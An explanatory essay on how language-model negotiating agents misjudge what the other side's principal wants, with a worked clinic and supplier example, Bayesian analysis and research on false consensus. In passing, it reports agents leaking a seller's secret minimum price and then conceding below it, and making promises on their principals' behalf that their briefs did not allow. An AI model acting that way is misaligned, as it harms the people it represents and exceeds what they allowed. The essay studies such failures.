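# How language-model agents misjudge what the other side's principal wants

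## How agents negotiate for different people, and what they must infer

In agent-to-agent negotiation, two language models bargain for different people or organizations. Each takes instructions from its own side, exchanges messages and offers with the other agent, and can close a deal. Companies already sell products with an agent on one side of the conversation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone for its users, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices. Negotiations with agents on both sides are newer, though in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) agents bought and sold employees' real belongings. A good deal depends on knowing what the other side wants. Neither agent can look that up, so each must infer it, mostly from what the other agent writes.

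### Who sees what

Suppose a clinic wants to buy equipment from a supplier, and each uses an AI agent to negotiate. The clinic and the supplier are the principals, the people or organizations the agents act for. For the clinic's agent, the supplier is the counterpart principal and the supplier's agent is the counterpart agent. For the supplier's agent, those terms refer to the clinic and the clinic's agent.

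Each principal briefs its agent in private. In the setup that Li and Shi describe, the other side can't see the facts in the brief or the channel that carries it, and the channel stays open during the talks so that the principal can add instructions or ask for news. The two agents share only the negotiation. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a public sheet of issues, a private table showing what each outcome was worth to its own side, a reservation value (the worst outcome its principal would accept) and the transcript so far. Neither agent had a direct view of the other principal. The clinic's agent hears what the supplier wants only after the supplier has put it in a brief and the supplier's agent has chosen how much to mention and how to word it.

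An agent's partner model is its estimate of the other principal's priorities, limits and beliefs. Older research on automated negotiation calls this an opponent model. Li and colleagues measured it by giving a language model the finished transcript and asking it for the other side's top priority, a full ranking of the issues, a numerical weight for each issue, any issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, and the other side's reservation value. They acknowledge that these answers may differ from whatever drove the agent's offers during the talks, so the deals themselves are a useful second source of evidence.

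In most such experiments, the agent represents no real person, and the "principal" is just the table of points. This is artificial, but it means there is a right answer against which to check an agent's estimate of the other side's priorities, whereas a real clinic may never have put numbers on its own.

### Theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the underlying ability to infer what others want, know and believe. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behavior. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21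 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff recognized another possible explanation for her success, which they called empathy. Sarah might understand that the actor wanted the bananas and then simply pick what she would do in his place. They proposed testing this by changing the actor. If her choices stayed the same whoever was on the screen, that would support the empathy explanation. Negotiation researchers now reverse this test with language models, keeping the other party fixed and changing the model's own interests.

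Premack later imagined the ape wondering, "What does he really want? What does he believe?", in a passage quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001). Developmental psychologists took up the question about belief. Testing it requires a false belief, because a child can predict what someone with a true belief will do by looking at the world, without considering the person's mind. Bloom and German (2000) recount that Wimmer and Perner devised their false-belief task for this reason in 1983, and that Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it two years later into the now standard "Sally–Anne" version. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, the object is moved while the character is away, and the child says where the character will look for it. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds got both of Wimmer and Perner's stories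 right, against 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. In a less famous part of their study, which is closer to negotiation, the character then meant either to deceive a rival about the object or to inform a friend, and children who had judged his belief correctly could usually say where he would send each of them. Children seem to understand desires more easily than beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that Western preschoolers understand that people can want different things before they understand false beliefs. But in a test of that kind the child is told what the other person likes, which a negotiator has to find out.

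Researchers then gave these tests to language models. To rule out memorized answers, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman had already shown that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, but the older GPT-3.5 missed the difference in many variations of this sort, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). More recent tests make the model act on its inference. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, put 28 models into a text game in which they could tell another player something,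 ask for information, or pass. Models older than GPT-5 performed at chance when they had to choose without writing out any reasoning, and the best models came close to perfect when they could reason first. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play repeated strategic games against programmed opponents. GPT-5 matched human players in one game and outperformed them in the other. Current models can evidently keep track of another party's beliefs in a small, well-defined world. In a negotiation, an agent must infer how the other side's principal weighs several wishes against each other, and its main source of evidence is someone working for that principal.

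### The clinic and the supplier

Much experimental research on negotiation uses tasks with several issues, where each option is worth some number of points to each party. The issues for the clinic and the supplier are the price, the delivery date, and the month in which the supplier trains the clinic's staff. Each principal's priority weights, which measure how much each issue matters to that principal, add up to 100.

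| Issue | Clinic's weight | Supplier's weight | Preferred outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 30 | 60 | clinic low, supplier high |
| Delivery date | 50 | 10 | clinic early, supplier late |
| Training month | 20 | 30 | both want May |

A side earns an issue's full weight at its preferred outcome, nothing at the other extreme, and points in proportion between the two. Each side's reservation value is 40. Let *p* be how far the price moves toward the supplier's figure, *d* how far delivery moves toward the clinic's date, and *m* how close training comes to May, each running from 0 to 1. Then:

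- value to the clinic = 30(1 − *p*) + 50*d* + 20*m*
- value to the supplier = 60*p* + 10(1 − *d*) + 30*m*

Joint value, the sum of what a deal is worth to both principals, comes to 40 + 30*p* + 40*d* + 50*m*. It rises as the price moves toward the supplier, as delivery moves toward the clinic, and as training moves toward May. (Adding the two columns treats a clinic point and a supplier point as equal, which is a convention of these experiments and says nothing about money or need.)

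The obvious deal is to split every issue down the middle. *Conflict Strength* (Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2022) describes this compromise as the usual yardstick in negotiation experiments. Here it gives each side 50 points, for a joint value of 100, and puts training in a month that neither side wants. If the supplier gets its price, the clinic gets its delivery date and training takes place in May, as both want, the clinic gets 50 + 20 = 70 points and the supplier gets 60 + 30 = 90, for a joint value of 160.

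| Deal | Clinic | Supplier | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's price, clinic's delivery date, training in May | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Supplier's price, clinic's delivery date, training halfway | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| Price and delivery halfway, training in May | 60 | 65 | 125 |
| Everything halfway | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Clinic's price, supplier's delivery date, training in May | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Price and delivery are what Majer and colleagues call integrative issues. The sides want opposite things on each but care to different degrees, so each side can concede on the issue that matters less to it. If both put the same weight on price, it would be a distributive issue, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Training is a compatible issue, where both principals want the same outcome, so neither has to give anything up as long as someone notices that they agree.

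Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of human negotiators overlooked interests they fully shared with the other side. They distinguished two errors, which turned out to be unrelated. The fixed-sum error is to assume that the other side's priorities are the reverse of one's own, which leaves nothing to trade. The incompatibility error is to assume a conflict where none exists. In the table, missing the trade between price and delivery and settling both halfway lowers joint value by 35 points, and failing to notice the shared wish for May lowers it by 25. An agent that makes both mistakes ends up with the fifty-fifty deal, 60 points below the best joint value.

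The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one side without making the other worse off. In this example, all of them put training in May. At one end, the clinic gets everything it wants and scores 100 points to the supplier's 30, and the supplier rejects the deal. Moving the price all the way toward the supplier lowers the clinic's score by 30 points and raises the supplier's by 60, giving 70 and 90. After that, the clinic can concede only on delivery, where it would lose 50 points and the supplier would gain 10. Between the two reservation values, the frontier runs from 95 for the clinic and 40 for the supplier, through 70 and 90, to 40 and 96. A deal on the frontier can therefore still be very lopsided. The fifty-fifty deal is well inside the frontier, since both sides would prefer 70 and 90.

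Every deal in the second table meets both reservation values, so two agents could sign any of them and report success to their principals. Li and colleagues observed this pattern in 160 negotiations between agents over five issues. The agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of their agreements lay on the Pareto frontier, and 76.6% missed the best outcome on the compatible issue. Packages drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides did about as well on both measures. Reaching the frontier is hard with 3,125 possible packages, so the average loss may be a fairer measure. On average, the agents left 20.5% of the attainable joint value unclaimed, which would be about 33 of the 160 points on the clinic and supplier's scale.

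### Mistakes about the other side

To find the best deal, the clinic's agent must discover that the supplier cares far more about price than delivery and would also like to train in May.

- Projection means letting one's own preferences shape one's estimate of someone else's, as when the clinic's agent assumes that the supplier too cares most about delivery.
- The agent may take the counterpart agent's manner for its principal's values and read a curt message as the mark of a hard-nosed supplier.
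- It may believe a claim about the supplier's limits that it has no way to verify, such as a lowest possible price.
- It may get a second-order belief wrong, that is, a belief about what another party believes, for instance by supposing that the supplier already knows how urgently the clinic needs the equipment.
- It may hold on to an early guess after later offers have contradicted it.
- It may treat the supplier as one mind when the sales, finance and training departments want different things.

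Separately, an agent can fail its own side by misunderstanding its principal. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports large differences in how well people instruct an agent to pursue their actual objectives, and warns of a "specification hazard" as a result. An agent can also understand its principal and still reveal what it was told to keep secret. In an example from Li and Shi, the seller of a used car tells an agent not to disclose the $12,000 minimum. The agent names the figure as soon as the buyer asks, and a turn later it agrees to $11,500.

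The clinic's agent could follow its brief exactly, leak nothing, and still get 50 points instead of 70 because it never learned what the supplier would trade. Complete secrecy might even make that outcome more likely. The clinic has good reason to hide its reservation value, but if its agent also hides that delivery matters most to the clinic, the supplier's agent is unlikely to propose the trade that would benefit both sides.

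## What a counterpart agent's messages reveal about its principal

Suppose the supplier's agent writes that it has very little room on price. The clinic's agent can infer from this that the supplier cares most about price only if the supplier said so in its brief and its agent passed that on faithfully. The clinic's agent saw neither happen.

### From preferences to messages

The supplier describes its preferences in a brief. Its agent then forms a strategy based on both the brief and the tendencies of the underlying language model, and the clinic's agent receives the resulting messages and offers. The economist Alex Imas draws a similar chain in his slides for *Agentic Interactions*, in which a principal instructs an agent, whose action leads to an outcome.

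Information can be lost at every step. A sales manager in a hurry may write "hold the price" and forget to mention the training month. An agent may press an issue its principal barely cares about in order to concede it later. The agent's tone may come from the model or the principal. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic let people choose how their agents would negotiate.

Agents also make promises that were not in their brief. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to settle which of two employees would take on a task, and some promised favors beyond that question. One agent turned the task down for its employee and consoled the colleague who would get it by promising the employee's notes on Monday. Another worked out what it could offer to make the colleague give way, and its reasoning described the offer as "a commitment on Carol's behalf – modest, within reason". Others wrote that they would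 "owe" the colleague one, apparently as a figure of speech, with no reasoning behind it. The colleague's agent could easily take any of these as a sign of what the employee was willing to do.

An agent may also give away more than its principal intended. Li and Shi include a failure they call posture, in which the agent reveals no forbidden fact but makes a remark such as the seller "seems pretty motivated". How often agents leak secrets depends heavily on the model. On newly written test items, models that judged requests case by case leaked a withheld fact in 18% of conversations, while models that refused requests broadly did so in 1%. An agent that reveals little may therefore do so because of the model its principal chose, not because the principal is secretive.

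### Bayes' rule for the whole chain

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Let *θ* be the supplier's preferences, *b* the brief, *s* the agent's strategy and habits, and *m* the messages and offers. Then:

P(*θ* | *m*) ∝ P(*θ*) × Σ P(*b* | *θ*) × P(*s* | *b*) × P(*m* | *b*, *s*)

The left side is the probability that the supplier has preferences *θ*, given what its agent has written and offered. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(*θ*) is how likely the clinic's agent thought those preferences were beforehand. The other terms are how likely a supplier with those preferences is to write a particular brief, how likely an agent with that brief is to adopt a particular strategy, and how likely that combination is to produce these messages. The sum Σ covers every possible brief and strategy because the clinic's agent sees neither.

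If the clinic's agent treats the supplier's agent as if it were the supplier, it leaves the brief out of this calculation. It may still allow for some bluffing or clumsy wording, but it assumes that the supplier wants whatever the supplier's agent is trying to achieve.

A small example shows the cost. Say the supplier's top priority is either price or delivery, and the clinic's agent starts out thinking them equally likely. The brief names the right priority 75% of the time. The agent conveys what is in its brief 80% of the time. With only two options, any error means naming the other one. A message can then match the truth in two ways:

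- the brief is right and the agent conveys it, with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60
- the brief is wrong and the agent misconveys it, so that the errors cancel, with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

After reading a message that names price, the clinic's agent should be 65% sure that price comes first. If it forgets about the brief, it will be 80% sure. From a starting point of 50%, the message should therefore raise the agent's confidence by 15 percentage points, half the 30-point rise if it forgets the brief.

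That can be enough to change a decision. Suppose a concession would gain the clinic 10 points if price is the supplier's priority and lose it 20 if it isn't. At a probability of 80%, the concession has an expected gain of 4 points (8 − 4), so it looks worth making. At 65%, it has an expected loss of half a point (6.5 − 7), and the clinic's agent would do better to keep asking questions.

Asking helps less than one might hope, though. Suppose the agent sends several messages, all naming price, and its slips are independent from one message to the next:

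| Messages naming price | Confidence if the agent is treated as the principal | Confidence with the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 94% | 72% |
| 3 | 98% | 74% |
| 5 | over 99% | 75% |

More messages make the clinic's agent surer of what is in the brief, but they can't justify more than 75% confidence about what the supplier wants, because a wrong brief produces the same wrong message every time. By the fifth message, an agent that forgot about the brief is almost certain what the supplier wants, and it is wrong in one case out of four.

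The slips may not be independent either. If whatever makes an agent misstate its brief affects all its messages alike, five messages provide no more evidence than one, and confidence should stay at 65%. Agents may also slip in one direction more than another, so how much a message reveals depends on what the agent would have written under a different brief. Suppose that in the 20% of cases where the agent ignores its brief, it always talks about price, perhaps because the model has learned that negotiations usually do. A message naming price then justifies 67% confidence in price, but a message naming delivery justifies 75% confidence in delivery, since only an agent with delivery in its brief would send one.

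### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

In the example, the clinic's agent knows the error rates, but a real agent would have to estimate them. For mathematical reasons, it couldn't do this just by watching the other agent, no matter how long it watched.

In AI research, inferring what someone wants from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model an actor as a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the actor values each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the actor's competence, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behavior and tries to infer the reward function from it.

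Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behavior. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that produces the observed behavior no matter what the actor wants. They also construct three absurd explanations that fit any behavior perfectly. The actor might want nothing and simply act this way. It might want to do exactly what it does. Or it might want the reverse and pick the worst available action every time.

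Suppose the supplier's agent pushes hard for a high price in every round. The supplier may want a high price and have a capable agent, or it may want a low price and have an agent that pursues the opposite of what the supplier wants. The offers fit both explanations equally well, so an observer who rejects the implausible second one does so by assuming that the agent is roughly competent.

More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the actor does in every situation. By contrast, some ambiguities that researchers already knew about are harmless. For instance, doubling every value in a reward function leaves behavior unchanged, but it also keeps preferences in the same order. Others disappear once the observer has seen a fully rational actor in enough different environments.

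It is tempting to reply that one should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and the absurd ones contain hardly anything else, so they are among the shortest. Reversing both the wishes and the planner of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length. (The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, as they acknowledge. One could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation happens to be the shortest, and what makes a language reasonable is an open question.)

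To use Bayes' rule, an observer needs the probability of a message given the supplier's preferences, which can't be calculated without first assigning a probability to each planner, meaning each way the supplier might turn preferences into choices. People still judge one another's wishes all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. But an estimate of what someone wants is only as good as the assumption about how they choose. A common assumption is that actors usually pick the better option and err at random. When the errors are systematic, an observer who assumes this can mistake them for preferences.

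An intermediary adds one more unknown. If the supplier negotiated in person, the clinic's agent would have to assume how the supplier turns its wishes into offers. When an agent negotiates for the supplier, the clinic's agent must assume both how the supplier turns its wishes into a brief and how the supplier's agent turns that brief into offers. Even if both agents ran on the same model and the clinic's agent could predict the other's behavior perfectly, it would recover the brief but still be only 75% sure of the supplier's priority.

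Assumptions about the agent can be badly wrong, too. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts gave every model the same kind of information about payoffs. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer captured on average 40% of the surplus (the value that a deal creates) with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Restricting the agents to numerical offers raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, even though the principal's goals stayed the same. Newer models may well divide the surplus differently, but an observer who takes tough bargaining as evidence of a tough principal needs to know how much of it comes from the vendor's model.

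Liang and Xu also distinguished how much a delay actually hurts a principal from the patience specified in its agent's prompt. In bargaining theory, the more patient side generally gets the better deal, so a principal has an incentive to make its agent act more patient than the principal really is. In their experiment, the patience set in the prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the surplus. If the supplier's agent seems in no hurry, the clinic's agent may have learned only what the prompt specifies, not how patient the supplier is.

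### Project Swap

The 75% accuracy of the brief in the example was invented, but Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measures something close to it. The experiment, published in September 2026, was a more controlled successor to Project Deal. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away, 201 in all according to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a report by the French technology outlet Clubic. Each participant chatted for about five minutes with Anthropic's model Claude about what they liked to read. An agent running on Claude then pitched, haggled and made deals with the other participants' agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

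Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the one their agent produced from the chat. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, so a typical agent put about 27 of the 45 pairs in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, especially as participants must have liked the books in many pairs about equally. But an agent on the trading floor that inferred its counterpart's ranking perfectly would still have learned a ranking that was wrong on 39% of pairs. If the worked example used 61% instead of 75%, a message would match the truth only 57% of the time (0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.39). The comparison is rough, because a supplier can probably name its top priority more reliably than a reader can convey a taste in novels.

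Anthropic found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their own participants, and less because of poor trading. Better negotiating could not have fixed this, since none of the agents had the missing information.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Clubic reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The more cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, yet the ruthless ones scored only 0.02 points higher. Agents on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, scored 0.12 points higher than agents on the smaller Haiku.

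Clubic reports that these scores came from Claude's ranking of the books, so they measure how well an agent obtained what Claude thought its participant wanted. A stronger model could score higher and still get its participant the wrong book.

The 61% figure probably reflects the limits of five-minute chats more than the limits of language. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 predict people's choices from their past reviews and descriptions of the items, using six large datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. GPT-5 did about as well as collaborative filtering trained on around a million interactions. Collaborative filtering is the standard method of predicting someone's choices from those of people with similar histories. The researchers attribute the result to reviews describing characteristics that many items share,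 whereas a purchase or click records a single choice.

The same may hold in a negotiation. An offer shows one package of terms. If the supplier's agent explains why the supplier wants a later delivery date (for example, its warehouse staff are away until June), the clinic's agent could learn something about several issues at once. Unlike a reviewer, however, the supplier's agent may have a reason to make up the explanation.

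### How much of the principal survives delegation

Agents' behavior can still depend on whom they work for, even though briefs lose so much and models have such strong habits. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra set up an experimental marketplace where people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with ordinary negotiations between people in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did. The researchers also matched each agent against different opponents to separate the effect of the person who wrote its instructions from that of its opponent. Differences between writers persisted, and the writer's identity often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared.

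An agent's messages can help an observer learn about its principal, but they are hard to interpret. The agents had no access to their principals' gender or personality, yet both helped predict how well the agents did, so the influence must have come through what people wrote in their instructions. Sometimes the effect was the opposite of the one seen in face-to-face bargaining, so experience with human negotiators could mislead an observer.

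People differ in how well they instruct agents, a skill Imas, Lee and Misra call "machine fluency". These differences make it even harder to infer what a principal wants from its agent's messages. When a seller's agent settles for a low price, the seller may be in a hurry or may have forgotten to give the agent a minimum, and the buyer's agent can't tell which from the price alone.

Instructions mattered less than the model in Project Swap, but that experiment varied different things from the one by Imas, Lee and Misra. Anthropic compared instructions that told agents what attitude to take. Imas, Lee and Misra had people write their own instructions and, as Liang and Xu note, used the same model throughout. Liang and Xu's result on patience suggests that a prompt has a large effect when it changes what the agent is trying to achieve, and Project Swap suggests that the effect is much smaller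 when the prompt changes only how aggressively the agent pursues its goal. Between real companies, both the models and the people writing the instructions differ, and the clinic's agent will often not know which model the supplier's agent runs on or who wrote its instructions.

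## Assuming the other side wants what you want

The clinic's agent is told what the clinic wants but has only indirect evidence of what the supplier wants, so it may assume the supplier wants the same things. People do much the same. In 1931, Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from other students. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) mentions over a hundred later studies that found a similar link between what people are like and what they think others are like.

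### The false-consensus effect

This link is usually called the false consensus effect, a name that comes from Ross, Greene and House's *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks what you think of the shop, then reveals that he has filmed your praise and asks you to sign a release so that he can use it in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated 76% on average, compared with 57% among those who would refuse. The gap ran in the same direction in all four stories and averaged 17 percentage points.

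When the choice was real, people still tended to expect others to choose as they did. Ross and colleagues asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed thought 62% of others would agree, while students who refused thought only 33% would.

People show false consensus when they think their own choice is more common than people who chose differently think it is. They don't have to believe they are in the majority. The students who refused to sign the release still expected most people to sign it. In Ross and colleagues' example, someone who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would, but finds it less odd than the rest of us do. Because the effect is a difference between groups, one mistaken estimate can't reveal projection. If the clinic's agent wrongly believes that the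 supplier cares most about delivery, it may be projecting or it may have misread a message.

### Three things an agent might project

A person has one set of preferences to project. An agent that guesses wrong about the supplier might have drawn on any of three:

- Tastes that the model acquired in training. A model may have a settled habit of treating prompt delivery as a good thing, whoever it works for.
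- Its own principal's payoff table. The clinic's agent reads that delivery is worth 50 points and price 30, and gives the supplier similar weights.
- The preferences of an average person or company. The agent may assume that this supplier cares most about price because most suppliers do.

Assuming the supplier is average isn't strictly projection, because the agent isn't reasoning from what its own side wants. It is often the best available guess, but it fails when the supplier is unusual. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the principal's payoff table by changing the table while keeping the model and transcript the same. If the agent's estimate of what the supplier wants changes, the agent is projecting its principal's table. If two models with the same table and transcript disagree, they may have different tastes or different ideas of the average supplier, and separating those explanations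 requires data on what suppliers want.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) ran into this difficulty in *People will agree what I think*, an early study of false consensus in language models. They gave the four stories from 1977 to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all long since superseded. They first let the models choose freely, using prompts that described 40 different student characters, but the choices varied too little to compare two groups. GPT-4, for example, voted for individually graded term papers all 40 times. So they told each model which option it had picked and asked how many people would agree. This measures how far a model assumes others share a position it was assigned, which is closer to projecting a principal's payoff table than to projecting a taste.

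The results depended heavily on the model and the story. Each figure below is the difference, in percentage points, between the estimates made after one assigned choice and those made after the other. For the students, it is the difference between the two groups.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Students in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
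| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space program | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

(Choi and colleagues give 17.2 as the students' gap for the space program, but in the 1977 paper that figure is the average over all four stories.) Changes to the prompt had equally uneven effects. Asking GPT-4 to reason before it answered reduced its gap on the space program from 20 points to almost nothing, but asking it to reason and then reconsider tripled its gap on the supermarket story.

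Tests that reuse famous experiments may also mislead because a model that has read about an experiment may reproduce the textbook result when it recognizes the setup. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran several classic psychology experiments on newer open models, sometimes naming the experiment in the prompt and sometimes presenting the same task as routine work. Bose tested five effects, including conformity but not false consensus. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer when the task looked routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt announced a replication of Asch's conformity experiment. A better test of projection would use invented material with a known right answer.

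### What projection costs the clinic

Suppose the clinic's agent understands that the supplier wants a high price, a late delivery date and training in May, but assumes that these matter to the supplier exactly as much as they matter to the clinic. With *p*, *d* and *m* as before (1 means the supplier's price, the clinic's delivery date and training in May), the clinic's own value is unchanged, and the rest of the agent's picture is:

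- supposed value to the supplier = 30*p* + 50(1 − *d*) + 20*m*
- supposed joint value = 80 + 40*m*

Price and delivery no longer affect the total, because whatever one side gains on them, the other appears to lose. The agent therefore finds nothing to trade. It recognizes only that training should take place in May, so it haggles over price and delivery. The next table shows how it would evaluate three deals, all with training in May.

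| Deal | Clinic | Supplier, as the clinic's agent sees it | Supplier in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery halfway | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Supplier's price, clinic's delivery date | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| Clinic's price, delivery 40% of the way to the clinic's date | 70 | 50 | 36 |

To the agent, the halfway deal looks exactly even. Compared with that deal, conceding on price in return for delivery seems to gain the clinic 10 points at the supplier's expense, although the supplier would actually gain 25. The agent also can't distinguish this trade from the deal in the bottom row, because it expects both to give the clinic 70 points and the supplier 50. The supplier would be very happy with the trade but would reject the bottom-row deal, which is worth less to it than its reservation value of 40.

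A supplier's agent that understood the clinic's priorities could still get the better deal by proposing the trade. The clinic would get 70 points instead of 60, so its agent ought to accept, even if it couldn't explain the supplier's generosity. If both agents project, however, they miss this trade. A supplier's agent that applies the supplier's weights to both sides values the halfway deal at 65 points for each, and the trade at 90 for the supplier and only 40 for the clinic. Both agents therefore calculate that meeting halfway splits the benefits equally. They agree to it, for a joint value of 125 points instead of 160, and nothing in the deal would reveal their mistake.

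### Seeing conflict where there is none

Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, argue that human bargainers come to expect a fixed-sum conflict because they use their own preferences as a cue to the other side's. As in the clinic example, a buyer and a seller usually want opposite things on price and delivery. If each issue also mattered as much to one as to the other, one side would lose as much from every concession as the other gained.

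An agent that fails to notice that the supplier also wants training in May makes a different and in a sense opposite mistake, because it assumes the two sides disagree when they don't. An agent that projected all of the clinic's preferences onto the supplier would get May right by accident. Thompson and Hastie found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation by Thompson in which the two sides had identical preferences on two of eight issues, and 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both wanted for at least one of those two.

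Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements were pervasive. They also note that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they know their interests match. A deal that puts training in the wrong month is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong belief than it appears, and it helps to ask the negotiators directly what they thought the other side wanted.

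An agent can make both mistakes in one negotiation, because one concerns how much the supplier cares about an issue and the other concerns which outcome it prefers. If the clinic's agent applies the clinic's weights to the supplier and also assumes that the supplier wants to avoid May, it estimates the supplier's value as 30*p* + 50(1 − *d*) + 20(1 − *m*). This estimate and the clinic's own value add up to 100 for every possible deal, so the agent's only reason to prefer one deal to another is that it gives the clinic more. The natural place to stop is an even split on every issue, which has a true joint value of 100.

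### When one's own view is evidence

Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that the students in the original experiments might have been reasoning well. His argument, as Krueger and Clement set it out, starts with an urn of red and blue chips. Nobody knows how many are blue, and every proportion is equally likely, so the best estimate before any draw is 50%. After *n* draws of which *k* were blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips in a large urn is:

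(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Drawing one blue chip raises the estimated share of blue chips to 2/3, and drawing one red chip lowers it to 1/3. Someone who has no idea how many people would wear a sandwich board can treat their own decision as one draw. People who would wear it should then estimate that 2/3 of people would, and people who wouldn't should estimate 1/3. Sound reasoning on both sides therefore produces a gap of 33 points, which is larger than the average gaps in the 1977 experiments. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors don't understand that a single observation can show how common something is, and that they call the inference a false-consensus effect when the observation is about oneself.

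If 70% of people like a film and everyone assumes that most others share their opinion of it, 70% of people will be right. So someone who doesn't know which of their opinions are unusual will usually be right to assume that most people share any given one.

Krueger and Clement accept that a sample of one is some evidence, but deny that people treat their own case as just one observation. A single observation should lose influence as better evidence comes in, but in three experiments they found that people's own case largely did not.

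In the first study, 122 students estimated how many adults would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. Krueger and Clement warned some of the students about the bias, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both with a third group. For every statement, students who agreed with it gave higher estimates on average than students who disagreed, and neither the warning nor the feedback reduced the bias.

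In the second experiment, students learned how one other student, supposedly picked at random, had answered the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Statistically, the other student's answer was as informative as their own. But their own answer changed their estimates by 21 points, compared with less than 10 for the other student's.

The third used the sandwich board again. Readers imagined meeting one participant who had agreed to wear it, then learned of three and finally twenty, all of whom had agreed. After learning of all twenty, readers who would have worn the board still gave estimates 15 points higher than those who would have refused. Krueger and Clement calculated that one case among twenty should make a difference of about 4.5 points.

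Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, found that the effect disappeared when representative information about other people was readily available and returned when people had to make a small effort to retrieve it. They concluded that the effect comes from failing to process this information, not from egocentrically giving one's own case special weight. That is hard to reconcile with the results from the readers who heard about twenty unanimous strangers. Their estimates rose with each larger group, so they did use the information, but the gap between those who would have worn the board and those who would have refused did not close as it should have.

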